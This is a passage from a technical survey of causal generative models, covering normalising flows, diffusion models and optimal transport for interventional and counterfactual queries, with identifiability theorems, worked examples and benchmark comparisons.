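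One trains a flow in each direction and chooses the direction whose flow has the higher likelihood on new data. On 108 real pairs of variables with a known direction, this was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the two best alternatives, a lead of about four pairs. With many variables, there are too many orders to try. CAREFL's answers to interventional and counterfactual queries assume a known order.

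Khemakhem and colleagues tested CAREFL's predictions of interventions on brain scans of 16 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. They trained the model on scans taken at rest, then used it to predict activity in one brain region while the electrodes stimulated another. The median error was 0.586, compared with 0.643 for a linear model and 0.655 for an additive noise model. This advantage is modest, given standard deviations of around 0.05. CAREFL also modelled only these two regions, although many others could influence both.

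### Recovering the noise of a whole system

*Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) drops the affine restriction and takes the causal order as given. Its model, Causal NF, assumes a graph without cycles, independent noise terms, and smooth mechanisms with smooth inverses.

The central theorem restates a result by Xi and Bloem-Reddy. It concerns two models with the same order, independent noise and mechanisms that increase in their own noise. If they produce the same data, an invertible function h_i for each variable converts the noise of one model into the noise of the other:

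ũ_i = h_i(u_i)

A trained flow might therefore recover the cube of a variable's true noise, but it cannot mix the noise of two variables. Since h_i does not depend on the parents, the two models also give the same counterfactuals.

The theorem requires every true mechanism to have a fixed direction. Javaloy and colleagues argue that one can rewrite any SCM of the kind they consider in increasing form by replacing each mechanism with the quantile function of the variable given its parents. But this rewriting is guaranteed to preserve only the data distribution. It turns the sign-flip model into the model without the flip, which has different counterfactuals.

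The smoothness assumption rules out such reversals when the parents are continuous and their range has no gaps. A mechanism that changed direction gradually would have to pass through a point where the noise has no effect, and it would not be invertible there. A reversal is still possible between values of a discrete parent, such as sex.

### What the graph adds to the order

A causal order specifies which variables may affect which others, and a graph also specifies which arrows are missing. Javaloy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of three variables, where x_1 = u_1, x_2 = 2x_1 + u_2 and x_3 = 3x_2 + u_3, and each u_i is a noise term.

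Solving for the noise gives u_3 = x_3 − 3x_2, which does not contain x_1 because no arrow runs from x_1 to x_3. Writing x_3 in terms of the noise gives x_3 = 6u_1 + 3u_2 + u_3. This contains every noise term, so the missing arrow can't be seen from this formula.

A flow that is given only the causal order lets x_1 influence u_3. Training would remove this influence if data were unlimited and optimisation perfect, but some of it usually remains with a finite sample, and x_3 would then still vary with x_1 after an intervention on x_2. If the graph is known, one can delete the connections that allow this influence from the network.

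Deleting connections works reliably only in a single-layer flow. With two layers, the second output of the first layer legitimately depends on x_1, and the second layer can pass that output on to u_3, which then wrongly depends on x_1 too. Like VACA's decoder, a flow built to run from noise to data needs at least as many layers as there are arrows in the longest directed path. Even then, its inverse may contain spurious dependencies.

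Javaloy and colleagues therefore use one layer that runs from data to noise and restrict its connections to those the graph allows. In a test on a chain of four variables, this design was the most accurate at modelling the data and estimating average effects and counterfactuals. For other designs, they add a penalty on every derivative that should be zero under the graph, and this also helped. The single layer computes all the noise values at once but must generate new samples one variable at a time.

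A single layer can fit any distribution only if it can represent any increasing function. An affine layer can shift and stretch the noise but cannot change the shape of its distribution, so it can fit a distribution only if the noise already has that shape.

Later models apply the same principle to data over time. *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026) adds a recurrent network that summarises each patient's history and passes the summary to the flow. According to the paper, without the graph constraint an intervention can spread from effect to cause, which biases the counterfactuals even if the flow fits the observed data correctly. *DoFlow* applies continuous normalising flows to forecasts under interventions.

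### Interventions that change the noise

The usual way to intervene on x_i is to replace its mechanism with a constant. This is awkward in a flow with several layers, because no single part of the network is the mechanism of x_i. Causal NF leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the noise so that x_i takes the chosen value α:

1. For a counterfactual, compute the noise u = T(x) of the observed unit. For an interventional query, draw u at random and generate x from it.
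2. Replace x_i with α in x.
3. Run the altered x through T and copy only the resulting u_i into u.
4. Generate all the variables again from u.

Suppose a unit in the chain has x = (1, 3, 10), so that u = (1, 1, 1), and we ask what x_3 would have been if x_2 had been 5. Since u_2 = x_2 − 2x_1, setting x_2 to 5 changes u_2 to 5 − 2 = 3. The other noise values stay at 1, and generating the variables again gives x = (1, 5, 16), so x_3 would have been 16.

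Formally, the distribution of the noise after the intervention is

p(u | do(x_i = α)) = δ(f_i(pa_i, u_i) = α) · ∏ p(u_j), over all j ≠ i

where δ puts all the probability on the one value of u_i that yields α. This value depends on the parents of x_i, so u_i is no longer independent of the other noise. The value α also has to be plausible under the original model, because the flow has learned nothing about values that never occur. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) uses this operator for algorithmic recourse, which looks for actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan.

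### Comparison with CAREFL and VACA

Javaloy and colleagues compared the three models on nonlinear synthetic systems. They gave CAREFL the new do-operator because its original one only worked for variables without parents. The table shows the typical error for average treatment effects and counterfactuals, averaged over five runs, and the reported times in microseconds.

| System | Model | Average effect | Counterfactual | Training time | Sampling time |
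|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, 3 variables | Causal NF | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| | CAREFL | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| | VACA | 4.78 | 4.19 | 28.82 | 70.65 |
| Two chains, 9 variables | Causal NF | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 3.05 |
| | CAREFL | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 8.25 |
| | VACA | 0.39 | 0.82 | 164.92 | 167.94 |
| Simpson's paradox, 4 variables | Causal NF | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 1.51 |
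| | CAREFL | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1.91 |
| | VACA | 0.89 | 1.50 | 49.26 | 79.20 |

The two flows fitted the observational data equally well on every system and differed only in the causal queries. In the triangle, an arrow connects every pair of variables, so the graph gives no information beyond the causal order, and the two flows have similar errors. In the nine-variable system, many arrows are missing, and Causal NF's counterfactual error is an eighth of CAREFL's.

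VACA was far less accurate than either flow and took about 55 to 317 times as long to train as Causal NF. In the VACA paper's experiments, however, VACA usually matched interventional distributions better than CAREFL. The improved do-operator may partly explain this reversal, but the two papers also used different systems and measures.

### Categories, partial graphs and credit decisions

Flows require continuous data. To handle a discrete variable, Causal NF adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each value, and rounding down recovers the original. The theory then assumes that the discrete variable is the integer part of a continuous one with a smooth, increasing mechanism. This in effect divides an interval into categories in numerical order, like the interval mechanisms in Oberst and Sontag's four-category example. The counterfactuals can therefore depend on how the analyst numbers the categories,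 which is reasonable for ordered categories such as income brackets but arbitrary for unordered ones such as loan purposes.

The graph may also be incomplete. If the analyst does not know how some variables affect one another, Causal NF groups them into a block and draws an arrow between two blocks whenever any of their members may be connected. The theorem then guarantees that each block's noise can be recovered as a whole, but the noise terms within a block may be mixed, so only interventions on whole blocks have a guaranteed answer.

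Javaloy and colleagues used both extensions on the German credit data from VACA's fairness audit, with seven discrete features in four blocks. They trained classifiers on the flow's noise values, leaving out the noise for sex. The F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with the share of positive cases it finds, was as follows:

| Inputs to the classifier | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
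|---|---|---|
| All variables | 72.3 | 76.0 |
| All variables except sex | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Only variables that sex does not affect | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| Noise values, without the one for sex | 73.1 | 77.4 |

The noise-based classifiers performed about as well as those using all the variables, with differences well within the variation between runs. Their measured unfairness was 0.00, but as in VACA's audit, this is guaranteed by construction because the same model supplies both the classifiers' inputs and the counterfactuals.

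### Hidden confounders and proxy variables

Causal NF gives wrong answers if a hidden confounder affects two of its variables. A remedy is to measure proxies, variables that carry information about the confounder. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose T partly by an illness's severity Z, which is missing from the data, and the outcome is Y = −2T + 3Z on average. A symptom score W, taken before treatment, equals Z plus random error. Adjusting for W alone does not remove all the confounding, because patients with the same score still differ in severity and those with more severe illness get higher doses.

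A second proxy can solve the problem. Fang and Liang (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders*, credit Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues with the result that causal effects are identifiable from one proxy on the treatment side and one on the outcome side. Let N be another measurement related to severity that has no effect of its own on W or Y. We can compare the averages in three groups:

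| Dose T | Second proxy N | Average score W | Average outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | high | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | medium | 2 | 2 |

At a dose of 1, the group with high N has a score one point higher and an outcome three points higher. The dose is the same, so the difference in outcome comes from severity. Averaging removes the random error in W, so the groups with an average score of 2 have the same average severity. Their outcomes are 4 at a dose of 1 and 2 at a dose of 2, so a unit of the drug lowers Y by 2, which is correct. Nonlinear systems need the stronger condition that the proxies vary with the confounder in enough different ways to distinguish its possible distributions.

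*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a causal flow. It uses variational inference, the method that trains the encoder of an autoencoder, to estimate the hidden confounders from the observed variables. A causal normalising flow models the observed variables, with the confounders among their causes. DeCaFlow requires continuous variables and a known graph that includes the hidden variables.

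According to the paper's theory, a single trained DeCaFlow correctly estimates every causal query that the do-calculus can identify. Suitable proxies can make other queries identifiable as well. Almodóvar and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual query is identifiable in their setting whenever the corresponding interventional query is. This result depends on the restricted mechanisms, since the no-effect and flipping coins are counterexamples for SCMs in general. The guarantees don't cover non-identifiable queries, but the model can still generate samples for them, so users should check the graph first.

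DeCaFlow outperformed existing methods across hundreds of queries on Ecoli70, a gene network with three hidden confounders and tens of observed variables. *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of test problems, independently tested DeCaFlow and other models on linear systems of 10 to 15 variables. When 60% of the variables were hidden, the accuracy of Causal NF and a diffusion-based model fell sharply. DeCaFlow was more reliable, with a mean error of 0.34, but it could not run on systems without hidden variables.

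*Controlling for Discrete Unmeasured Confounding in Nonlinear Causal Models* (Burauel et al., 2025) uses a flow to correct for hidden confounding. The correction relies on the assumptions that the confounder is discrete and that the data are a piecewise affine transformation of a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

### Imputing the confounder

Fang and Liang treat the hidden confounder as missing data. Their method, CI-StoNet, models the confounder Z and the outcome Y with two networks, given the treatment A:

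Z = μ_1(A) + e_z and Y = μ_2(Z, A) + e_y

Both error terms are Gaussian. The first equation describes which values of Z are likely for a given treatment; it does not mean that the treatment causes the confounder. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the gradient of the probability, draws values of Z that fit the observed treatment and outcome. In the second, the networks update their weights, treating these values as data, under a prior that favours few connections. To estimate the average outcome under treatment a, the method draws Z for each unit given the treatment it actually received, then averages μ_2(Z, a) over these draws.

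Fang and Liang claim identification only within this class of models, and only for the average outcome under a fixed treatment. Even this claim is doubtful when the data contain just A and Y. Suppose Z = A and Y = Z + e_y in one model, while A = Z and Y = Z + e_y in another. Let A and e_y be independent with mean zero, and have the same distributions in both models. Then Y = A + e_y in both, so the models fit the same data, and each has two connections. But setting A to a makes the average outcome a in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second, where Z does not depend on A. The theorem can hold only if its technical conditions exclude such pairs, and we cannot check those conditions from the data.

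CI-StoNet also has a version that uses proxies, in which a network predicts Z from the proxies X, and Z then influences treatment and outcome. In a simulation with five hidden confounders and 100 proxies, its error for individual treatment effects was 0.37, compared with 0.43 for Dragonnet, the best of nine alternatives, and 0.62 for an autoencoder designed for proxies. On ten datasets from a 2019 competition, its error for the average effect was 0.071, compared with 0.082 for the next best method.

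Those comparisons include no causal flow, so they do not show whether CI-StoNet is more accurate than DeCaFlow. CI-StoNet estimates treatment effects, while DeCaFlow covers many interventional and counterfactual queries with one model. CI-StoNet also accepts binary treatments, whereas *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) lists the restriction to continuous treatments as a limitation of DeCaFlow. Both methods depend on a correct graph. For example, with several treatments, CI-StoNet can absorb an overlooked mediator into the imputed confounder, which biases the estimated effects.

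### One noise value for every number

Fitting a flow by maximum likelihood does not test whether the noise terms are independent, as Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can test the recovered noise for dependence, which would reveal a poor fit or a missing arrow. But this test can miss a hidden confounder. If the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, a flexible flow can turn any continuous data into independent noise, even if the true noise was dependent.

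A flow also preserves dimension, so it has the same number of noise values as observed values. This is a problem when one variable is an exact function of others, as body mass index is of height and weight, because the data then lie on a surface with no volume and have no density for the flow to learn.

The opposite case, with more sources of noise than observed numbers, is harder to notice. Suppose a patient's outcome is U_1 without a drug and U_2 with it, where U_1 and U_2 are independent standard normal variables. Knowing the outcome without the drug then doesn't help predict the outcome with it. A flow has only one noise value for the outcome, so it fits the data perfectly with Y = U and predicts that every patient's outcome would have been the same under the other treatment.

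## Diffusion-based causal models

A normalising flow can recover the noise behind an observation because each of its layers has an exact inverse, but this requirement restricts the networks it can use. A diffusion model can use networks without exact inverses. It learns to remove noise from data, and its deterministic version can also run in reverse, turning an observation into noise that would generate it.

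### Adding and removing noise

Let x_0 be a data point and ε standard normal noise. A diffusion model mixes the two in steps:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t falls from 1 at step 0 to almost 0 at the last step T, so x_T is nearly pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from x_t and t by minimizing the squared error. To generate a sample, one draws x_T at random and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

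The original sampler also adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same x_T can lead to many different samples. It is slow as well. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, report that generating 50,000 small images took about 20 hours, compared with less than a minute for a GAN. They propose a deterministic sampler, DDIM, that uses the same trained network and is 10 to 50 times faster. If ε̂ is the network's prediction at x_t, each step first estimates the finished data point and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

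x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_(t−1)) · ε̂

Suppose α_t = 0.36, α_(t−1) = 0.64, x_t = 2 and ε̂ = 1. Then x̂_0 = (2 − 0.8)/0.6 = 2, and x_(t−1) = 0.8 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 2.2. The starting noise completely determines the finished sample. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) evaluates ways of recovering that noise from an image.

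The simplest way is to run the same formulas towards higher noise levels. From 2.2, a prediction of 1 gives x̂_0 = (2.2 − 0.6)/0.8 = 2 and x_t = 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, the starting value. In practice, the network's prediction at 2.2 differs slightly from its prediction at 2, so the round trip is not exact. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller, because both directions then follow the same differential equation. DDIM acts as an encoder when run towards noise and as a decoder when run towards data.

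Two solutions of such an equation never cross, so if x is a single number, a larger value always has a larger encoding, as in an increasing flow.

### One diffusion model per variable

In *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries*, Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023) build a causal model called DCM from these encoders and decoders. They assume a known causal graph and no hidden confounders. Each variable with parents has its own small diffusion network, which takes as input the variable's noisy value, the step number and the parents' clean values. The networks train independently, so they can train in parallel.

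To produce an interventional sample, DCM goes through the variables in causal order:

1. If the intervention sets the variable, use the chosen value.
2. If the variable has no parents, draw a value from the training data.
3. Otherwise, draw fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and decode it together with the parent values generated so far.

An observational sample skips the first step. For a counterfactual, DCM starts from an observed unit:

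1. If the intervention sets the variable, use the chosen value.
2. If the intervention cannot affect the variable, keep the observed value.
3. Otherwise, encode the observed value with the observed parents, then decode the result with the counterfactual parents.

If Y = 2X + U, where U is standard normal noise, then a unit with X = 1 and Y = 3 has an outcome one standard deviation above the average for X = 1. A perfectly trained model therefore encodes that outcome as 1. Decoding 1 with X = 0 gives Y = 1, which is the correct counterfactual.

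### From reconstruction error to counterfactual error

Chao and colleagues prove a theorem about encoders and decoders in general. Let X = f(pa, U) be a single number whose noise U is uniform and independent of the parents, and let g be the encoder and h the decoder. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The true mechanism f is differentiable and strictly increasing in U for all parent values.
- The encoding g(X, pa) is independent of the parents.
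- The encoder is invertible and differentiable in X for all parent values.

The conclusion is that g(X, pa) = q(U) for some invertible function q, so the encoding contains exactly the same information as the true noise. This leads to a bound on the counterfactual error. Let x be the observed value, and x′ the true counterfactual value under new parents pa′. The same noise u produces both, so

g(x, pa) = q(u) = g(x′, pa′)

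The model's answer, h(g(x, pa), pa′), therefore equals h(g(x′, pa′), pa′), which is the result of encoding and decoding the true counterfactual x′. If encoding and decoding never change a value by more than τ, the model's answer is within τ of x′.

As stated, the theorem has a gap. Suppose X = U regardless of the value of a binary parent, and an encoder returns x when the parent is 0 and 1 − x when the parent is 1. All three assumptions hold and reconstruction is perfect, but changing the parent turns x into 1 − x when it should stay the same. The proof treats a decreasing encoder as harmless because its sign can be reversed, but this works only if the encoder is increasing for all parent values or decreasing for all of them. DCM's encoder for a single number always increases if its steps are small enough, so the gap affects only the other encoder–decoder models that the theorem is meant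 to cover.

### What the data can confirm

The bound depends on the reconstruction error at the counterfactual point, which may lie in a region with little training data. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but its average over the dataset can be low even when the error at that point is high.

Whether the encoding is independent of the parents can also be tested. Chao and colleagues fitted DCM 100 times to data from X_2 = X_1² + U_2 and tested each fit. If the encodings were independent of X_1, the p-values would average 0.5, and about a tenth of them would be below 0.1. They averaged 0.196, and a tenth were below 0.004. For a correctly specified regression model, the average was 0.419. Chao and colleagues conclude that the test does not consistently reject independence, but DCM's p-values are too low for its encodings to be fully independent. The noise schedule probably contributes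 to the dependence. With their settings, √α_T is still about 0.07 at the last step, so the encoding still depends slightly on the data and therefore on the parents.

This dependence comes from imperfect training, and a longer schedule or a better network can reduce it. In the limit, the encodings are standard normal for every value of the parents, whatever the true mechanism is, so passing the test is no evidence that the mechanism is increasing. If the sign-flip model were true, DCM could pass the test and reconstruct every observation but still give wrong counterfactuals. As the theory of bijective models showed, the assumption of monotonicity has to be justified by knowledge of the system. The assumption that there are no hidden confounders has to be justified in the same way.

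For variables with three or more dimensions, Chao and colleagues need a further assumption to exclude the rotations that Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman described. They assume that the function from the true noise to the encoding only rotates, scales and shifts the noise, with the same rotation for all parent values. They call this assumption "highly restrictive and difficult to verify".

### Simulations against VACA and CAREFL

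The main simulations used two ten-variable graphs, a ladder and a random graph. Every variable had three dimensions, so the theorem for single numbers does not apply. The true mechanisms were randomly generated neural networks, with noise that was either additive or entered in an arbitrary way. Each model trained on 5,000 samples. The table shows the average squared counterfactual error over 20 runs, multiplied by 100. The additive noise model is a regression that takes the residual as the noise.

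| System | DCM | Additive noise model | VACA | CAREFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, additive | 3.4 | 10.7 | 41.0 | 17.5 |
| Ladder, non-additive | 4.3 | 10.7 | 27.4 | 22.3 |
| Random, additive | 9.5 | 23.7 | 82.1 | 52.6 |
| Random, non-additive | 20.1 | 44.8 | 124.8 | 54.3 |

DCM has the lowest error in every row, although in the last row the standard deviations are larger than the averages. Its advantage on interventional queries is much smaller. The distance from the true interventional distribution was 1.4 to 1.6 for DCM, 1.6 to 1.9 for the additive noise model, 3.5 to 5.1 for VACA, and 14 to 17 for CAREFL.

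The comparison favours DCM in network size. DCM's hidden layers had 128, 256 and 256 units, whereas VACA and CAREFL used their default settings of 8 to 16 units per layer. DCM still trained faster, taking 15 minutes compared with 143 for VACA and 111 for CAREFL. The comparison omits the strongest flow, CAREFL's more accurate successor Causal NF, because Chao and colleagues could not adapt its code.

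On smaller graphs, DCM's counterfactual estimates were much less accurate when the mechanism was not monotone. Its squared error was 0.003 on a chain of three variables with additive noise, but 0.76 on a chain with non-additive noise, even though the model fitted the observational data equally well. The variables had a variance of about 1, so an error of 0.76 is probably little better than always guessing the average. The other methods did worse on the non-additive chain, with errors from 0.89 to 1.06.

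The second variable in the non-additive chain, before rescaling, was

X_2 = 1 / ((U_2 + X_1)² + 0.5)

If X_1 = 0, noise values of 1 and −1 both give X_2 = 0.67. If X_1 had been 1, a noise value of 1 would have given X_2 = 0.22, and a noise value of −1 would have given X_2 = 2. An encoder that returns a single noise value cannot represent both possibilities.

### Brain scans and average effects

Chao and colleagues also repeated CAREFL's brain-stimulation experiment, using data from 14 epilepsy patients. They left out VACA because of implementation difficulties.

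| Model | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.598 | 0.578 |
| CAREFL | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Linear model | 0.605 | 0.604 |
| Additive noise model | 0.675 | 0.650 |

DCM and CAREFL have the same median error, and the linear model is almost as good. Chao and colleagues suggest that the relation is close to linear. They also point out that each prediction is compared with a single noisy measurement, so even a perfect model would have a large error.

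In another test, Chao and colleagues used DCM to estimate each person's counterfactual outcome, then averaged the differences between actual and counterfactual outcomes. For a childcare programme with a known average effect of 4.021 on test scores, the DCM estimate was 4.013. For a training programme that raised earnings by 1,640 dollars, it was 1,580. They take this as evidence that the individual counterfactuals were accurate, but a model can estimate the average correctly even when its individual counterfactuals are wrong, as in the sign-flip example.

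### Larger graphs and hidden confounders

Knowing the graph can greatly reduce the amount of data a diffusion model needs. Chen, Shen and Pan (2026), in *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference*, also train one conditional model per variable. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the networks' squared error shrinks with the sample size n at least as fast as

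n^(−2β/(q + 2β))

Here β measures how smooth the distributions are, and q is the largest combined dimension of any variable and its parents. Without the graph, q would be the combined dimension of all the variables. In a chain of ten one-dimensional variables, q is 2 instead of 10. For this chain with β = 2, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with the graph and about 3,200 times as much without it.

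Chen, Shen and Pan's sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so it can answer interventional queries but provides no encoding for counterfactuals. They use it to test individual arrows in the graph by fitting a model without the arrow, generating artificial datasets from that model, and checking whether the real data show a stronger dependence than the artificial data do. They applied the test to disputed links in a network of signalling proteins. Because they assume independent noise, a hidden common cause of two proteins could be mistaken for an arrow between them.

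DCM is equally vulnerable to hidden confounders. *Diffusion Model in Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounders* (Shimizu, 2023) extends it by using the back-door criterion to choose the decoder's inputs. In the drug example, resistance affects survival but is not recorded, so the survival decoder would receive hypertension alongside the drug. On synthetic data with unmeasured confounders, the extended version was more accurate than DCM. The extended version requires a recorded set of variables that blocks all the confounding, so it does not cover front-door problems such as the diet study. ID-GEN can answer interventional queries in those cases.

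### Steering an image with a classifier

*Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) used DDIM to generate counterfactual images a year before DCM. Its model, Diff-SCM, has two variables, a class c and an image x that c causes. The diffusion network learns from the images alone, and a separate classifier learns to recognise the class from noisy images.

For a counterfactual, Diff-SCM encodes the image and then decodes it with a modified noise prediction:

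ε̂ − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(c′ | x_t)

The gradient ∇ shows how to change the image so that the classifier assigns a higher probability to the new class c′, and s sets the strength of the change. With s = 0, decoding reconstructs the original. By Bayes' rule, s = 1 turns the model of all images into a model of images in class c′. With s = 3, the result belongs to the new class but has little in common with the original.

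Sanchez and Tsaftaris propose counterfactual latent divergence as a score for this trade-off. It compares the distance between the original and the edited image with the distances between the original and real images of both classes. On handwritten digits, s = 0.7 gave the best (lowest) score, 1.08, compared with 1.19 and 1.25 for two methods designed to explain classifiers. The comparison somewhat favors Diff-SCM, because Sanchez and Tsaftaris used the same score to choose s.

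A more basic weakness is that the encoder never receives the class. Each image has its own encoding, so the encoding of an image of a 3 must contain the information that it is a 3. The encoding therefore depends on the parent, the class, which violates the second assumption of the DCM theorem, and the classifier has to counteract this information during decoding. Sanchez and Tsaftaris also point out that if a third variable affects both the class and the image, the classifier learns to use that variable to predict the class, and its gradient then changes features that the intervention should not affect.

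### A code that preserves identity

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) gives the parents to the network during both encoding and decoding, as DCM does. An image's encoding is then a noise map with as many values as the image has pixels. The map mostly records low-level structure, and the network changes it at every step, so high-level features such as a person's facial structure can drift.

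To prevent this, they add a second encoder that compresses the image into a short code z. The resulting diffusion autoencoder works as follows:

1. Compute z from the image.
2. Run DDIM towards noise, given z and the observed parents, to get the noise map u.
3. Change the parents.
4. Run DDIM from u towards the image, given the same z and the new parents.

The decoder receives z at every step. Training minimises the usual error in predicting the noise, plus the KL penalty of an ordinary VAE.

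Diffusion models often pay too little attention to their conditions, so Rasal and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance. During training, they sometimes replace the conditions with a "no condition" token. During decoding, they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

ε̂_none + ω · (ε̂_cond − ε̂_none), with ω > 1

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) explains that this kind of guidance affects only the prediction step. Encoding and decoding then no longer follow the same path, so the image changes even when an edit leaves every parent unchanged.

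The next table shows this drawback on Morpho-MNIST, where the intervention changes the digit. The reconstruction error is the average change per pixel when no parent changes, as a percentage of the full brightness range.

| Method | Intended digit recognised (%) | Reconstruction error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-SCM | 17.0 | 0.41 |
| Noise map only, ω = 1.5 | 99.6 | 0.62 |
| Noise map only, ω = 3 | 99.95 | 1.92 |
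| Noise map and code, ω = 1.5 | 97.5 | 0.34 |
| Noise map and code, ω = 3 | 99.9 | 1.20 |

Diff-SCM reconstructs well but hardly responds to the intervention, as expected if its encoding contains the digit. Adding the code lowers the reconstruction error at both guidance strengths, but the classifier recognises the intended digit slightly less often. In a test with more variables, the hierarchical autoencoder of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had a reconstruction error of 0.008%, compared with 0.94% for the guided model with a code, but the autoencoder's residual makes reconstruction almost automatic.

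On celebrity photographs, the code reduced the perceptual distance between the original and the edited face from 0.171 to 0.096 when the intervention added or removed glasses, but the score for getting the glasses right fell from 99.1 to 96.9. In early experiments, adding a smile sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses, because the attributes were correlated in the data. Rasal and colleagues reduced the problem by adding sex, lipstick, baldness and hats as parents of the image. They can also adjust the "no condition" token at each step so that the guided path stays close to the encoding path. This preserves backgrounds and hairstyles better, but takes about three minutes per image.

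Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that the code, like that of an ordinary VAE, is not identifiable, and they do not guarantee that it contains no information about the parents. They choose the code's size and the weight of the KL penalty so that edits take effect while the person remains recognisable.

Some mammograms contain triangular or circular skin markers, which classifiers can mistake for signs of cancer. In the medical application, the model removed 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. Checking that a marker is gone is easy, but it does not establish that the generated tissue matches what the marker covered.

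## Counterfactual images: optimal transport flows and editing without inversion

If a mechanism for a single number increases in its noise, a unit keeps its rank when its parents change, and this determines its counterfactual. This argument does not extend to images, because they have no natural order from lowest to highest. A greyscale x-ray of 192 × 192 pixels has 36,864 brightness values, so an invertible mechanism for it needs 36,864 noise values. One x-ray may be brighter in the lungs but darker at the heart than another, so "increasing in the noise" has no single meaning. A triangular flow avoids the problem only by fixing an arbitrary order of the pixels. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) instead requires the mechanism to be the one that moves the noise least, of all the ways to turn noise into images.

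### Flow matching

Their models use flow matching, which trains a network to move noise towards data. Each training step takes a noise point u and a data point x and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) · u + t · x

As t goes from 0 to 1, this point moves from u to x in a straight line with velocity x − u. For example, if u = 1 and x = 3, the point is at 2 when t = 0.5, and its velocity is 3 − 1 = 2. The network receives x_t, t and the parent values, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error. Many such straight lines pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity.

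The model generates an image by starting from random noise and following the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. To produce a counterfactual, it follows the velocities backwards from the observed image using the observed parents, then forwards using the new parents. As with deterministic diffusion, two paths never cross, so in one dimension the flow is an increasing function of the noise. In more dimensions, paths can wind around each other without crossing, so two flows can generate the same images from different noise.

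### Least-cost maps

Let T be the map from noise to images for one value of the parents. Optimal transport looks for the map that produces the right distribution of images at the smallest average cost ‖u − T(u)‖². Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that, under mild conditions, exactly one map does this, and that it is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a gradient is simply an increasing function. In any dimension, it satisfies

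(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

which means that the difference between two outputs never points against the difference between their noise values.

This inequality is a natural extension of monotonicity, but it does not make the mechanism unique, because a rotation by 45 degrees also satisfies it. The least-cost requirement excludes rotations. In the earlier example, where a rival model rotates two-dimensional noise by 90 degrees, the original model has zero cost because it leaves every point in place, whereas the rotation moves points by an average squared distance of 4.

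The dynamic version of the problem is to find the velocity field that carries the noise to the data with the least average squared speed. Its solution moves every point in a straight line and gives the same optimal transport map. A flow-matching network can therefore represent the mechanism if training produces this particular velocity field.

### What the theorem fixes

The main theorem assumes that the noise terms are independent and that the image's noise is uniform on a cube with as many dimensions as the image. It also assumes that the images have densities bounded above and away from zero on bounded, convex regions. Each mechanism must be the least-cost map from the noise to the images with the given parents. That map is then unique and almost everywhere invertible, so any two models of this kind that fit the data give the same counterfactual image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also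 cover front-door graphs with a hidden confounder, where an invertible mechanism is enough if the confounder's distribution varies sufficiently with the treatment.

The theorem further states that the map from the observed to the counterfactual image satisfies the inequality above, which the paper interprets as preserving rank order. The proof shows this only for a weighted version of the inequality, and the ordinary version can fail. Suppose the noise is uniform on the unit square, and

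X = (U₁, U₂/10) under one parent value, and X = (U₁ + U₂, U₁ + 2U₂) under another

Both mechanisms are optimal transport maps. The first component of X is 0.6 higher for a unit with noise (0.8, 0.1) than for a unit with noise (0.2, 0.9), but 0.2 lower after the parent changes. Each unit's counterfactual is still unique, but changing the parent can reverse which of two people scores higher on some measure.

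The choice of noise distribution matters more. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that it is essentially arbitrary holds in one dimension, but *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) gives a counterexample in two. Without treatment, the two outcomes are independent standard normal variables. With treatment, their variances are 1.25 and 2 and their covariance is 1.5. One model starts from standard normal noise, and the other from noise whose first component has twice the standard deviation. Both use least-cost maps and fit the data perfectly. For an untreated patient at (1, 0), the outcome with treatment would have been (0.85, 0.73) under the first model and (1, 1) under the second. The theorem thus gives one answer for each noise distribution, and these data cannot be used to determine which is correct.

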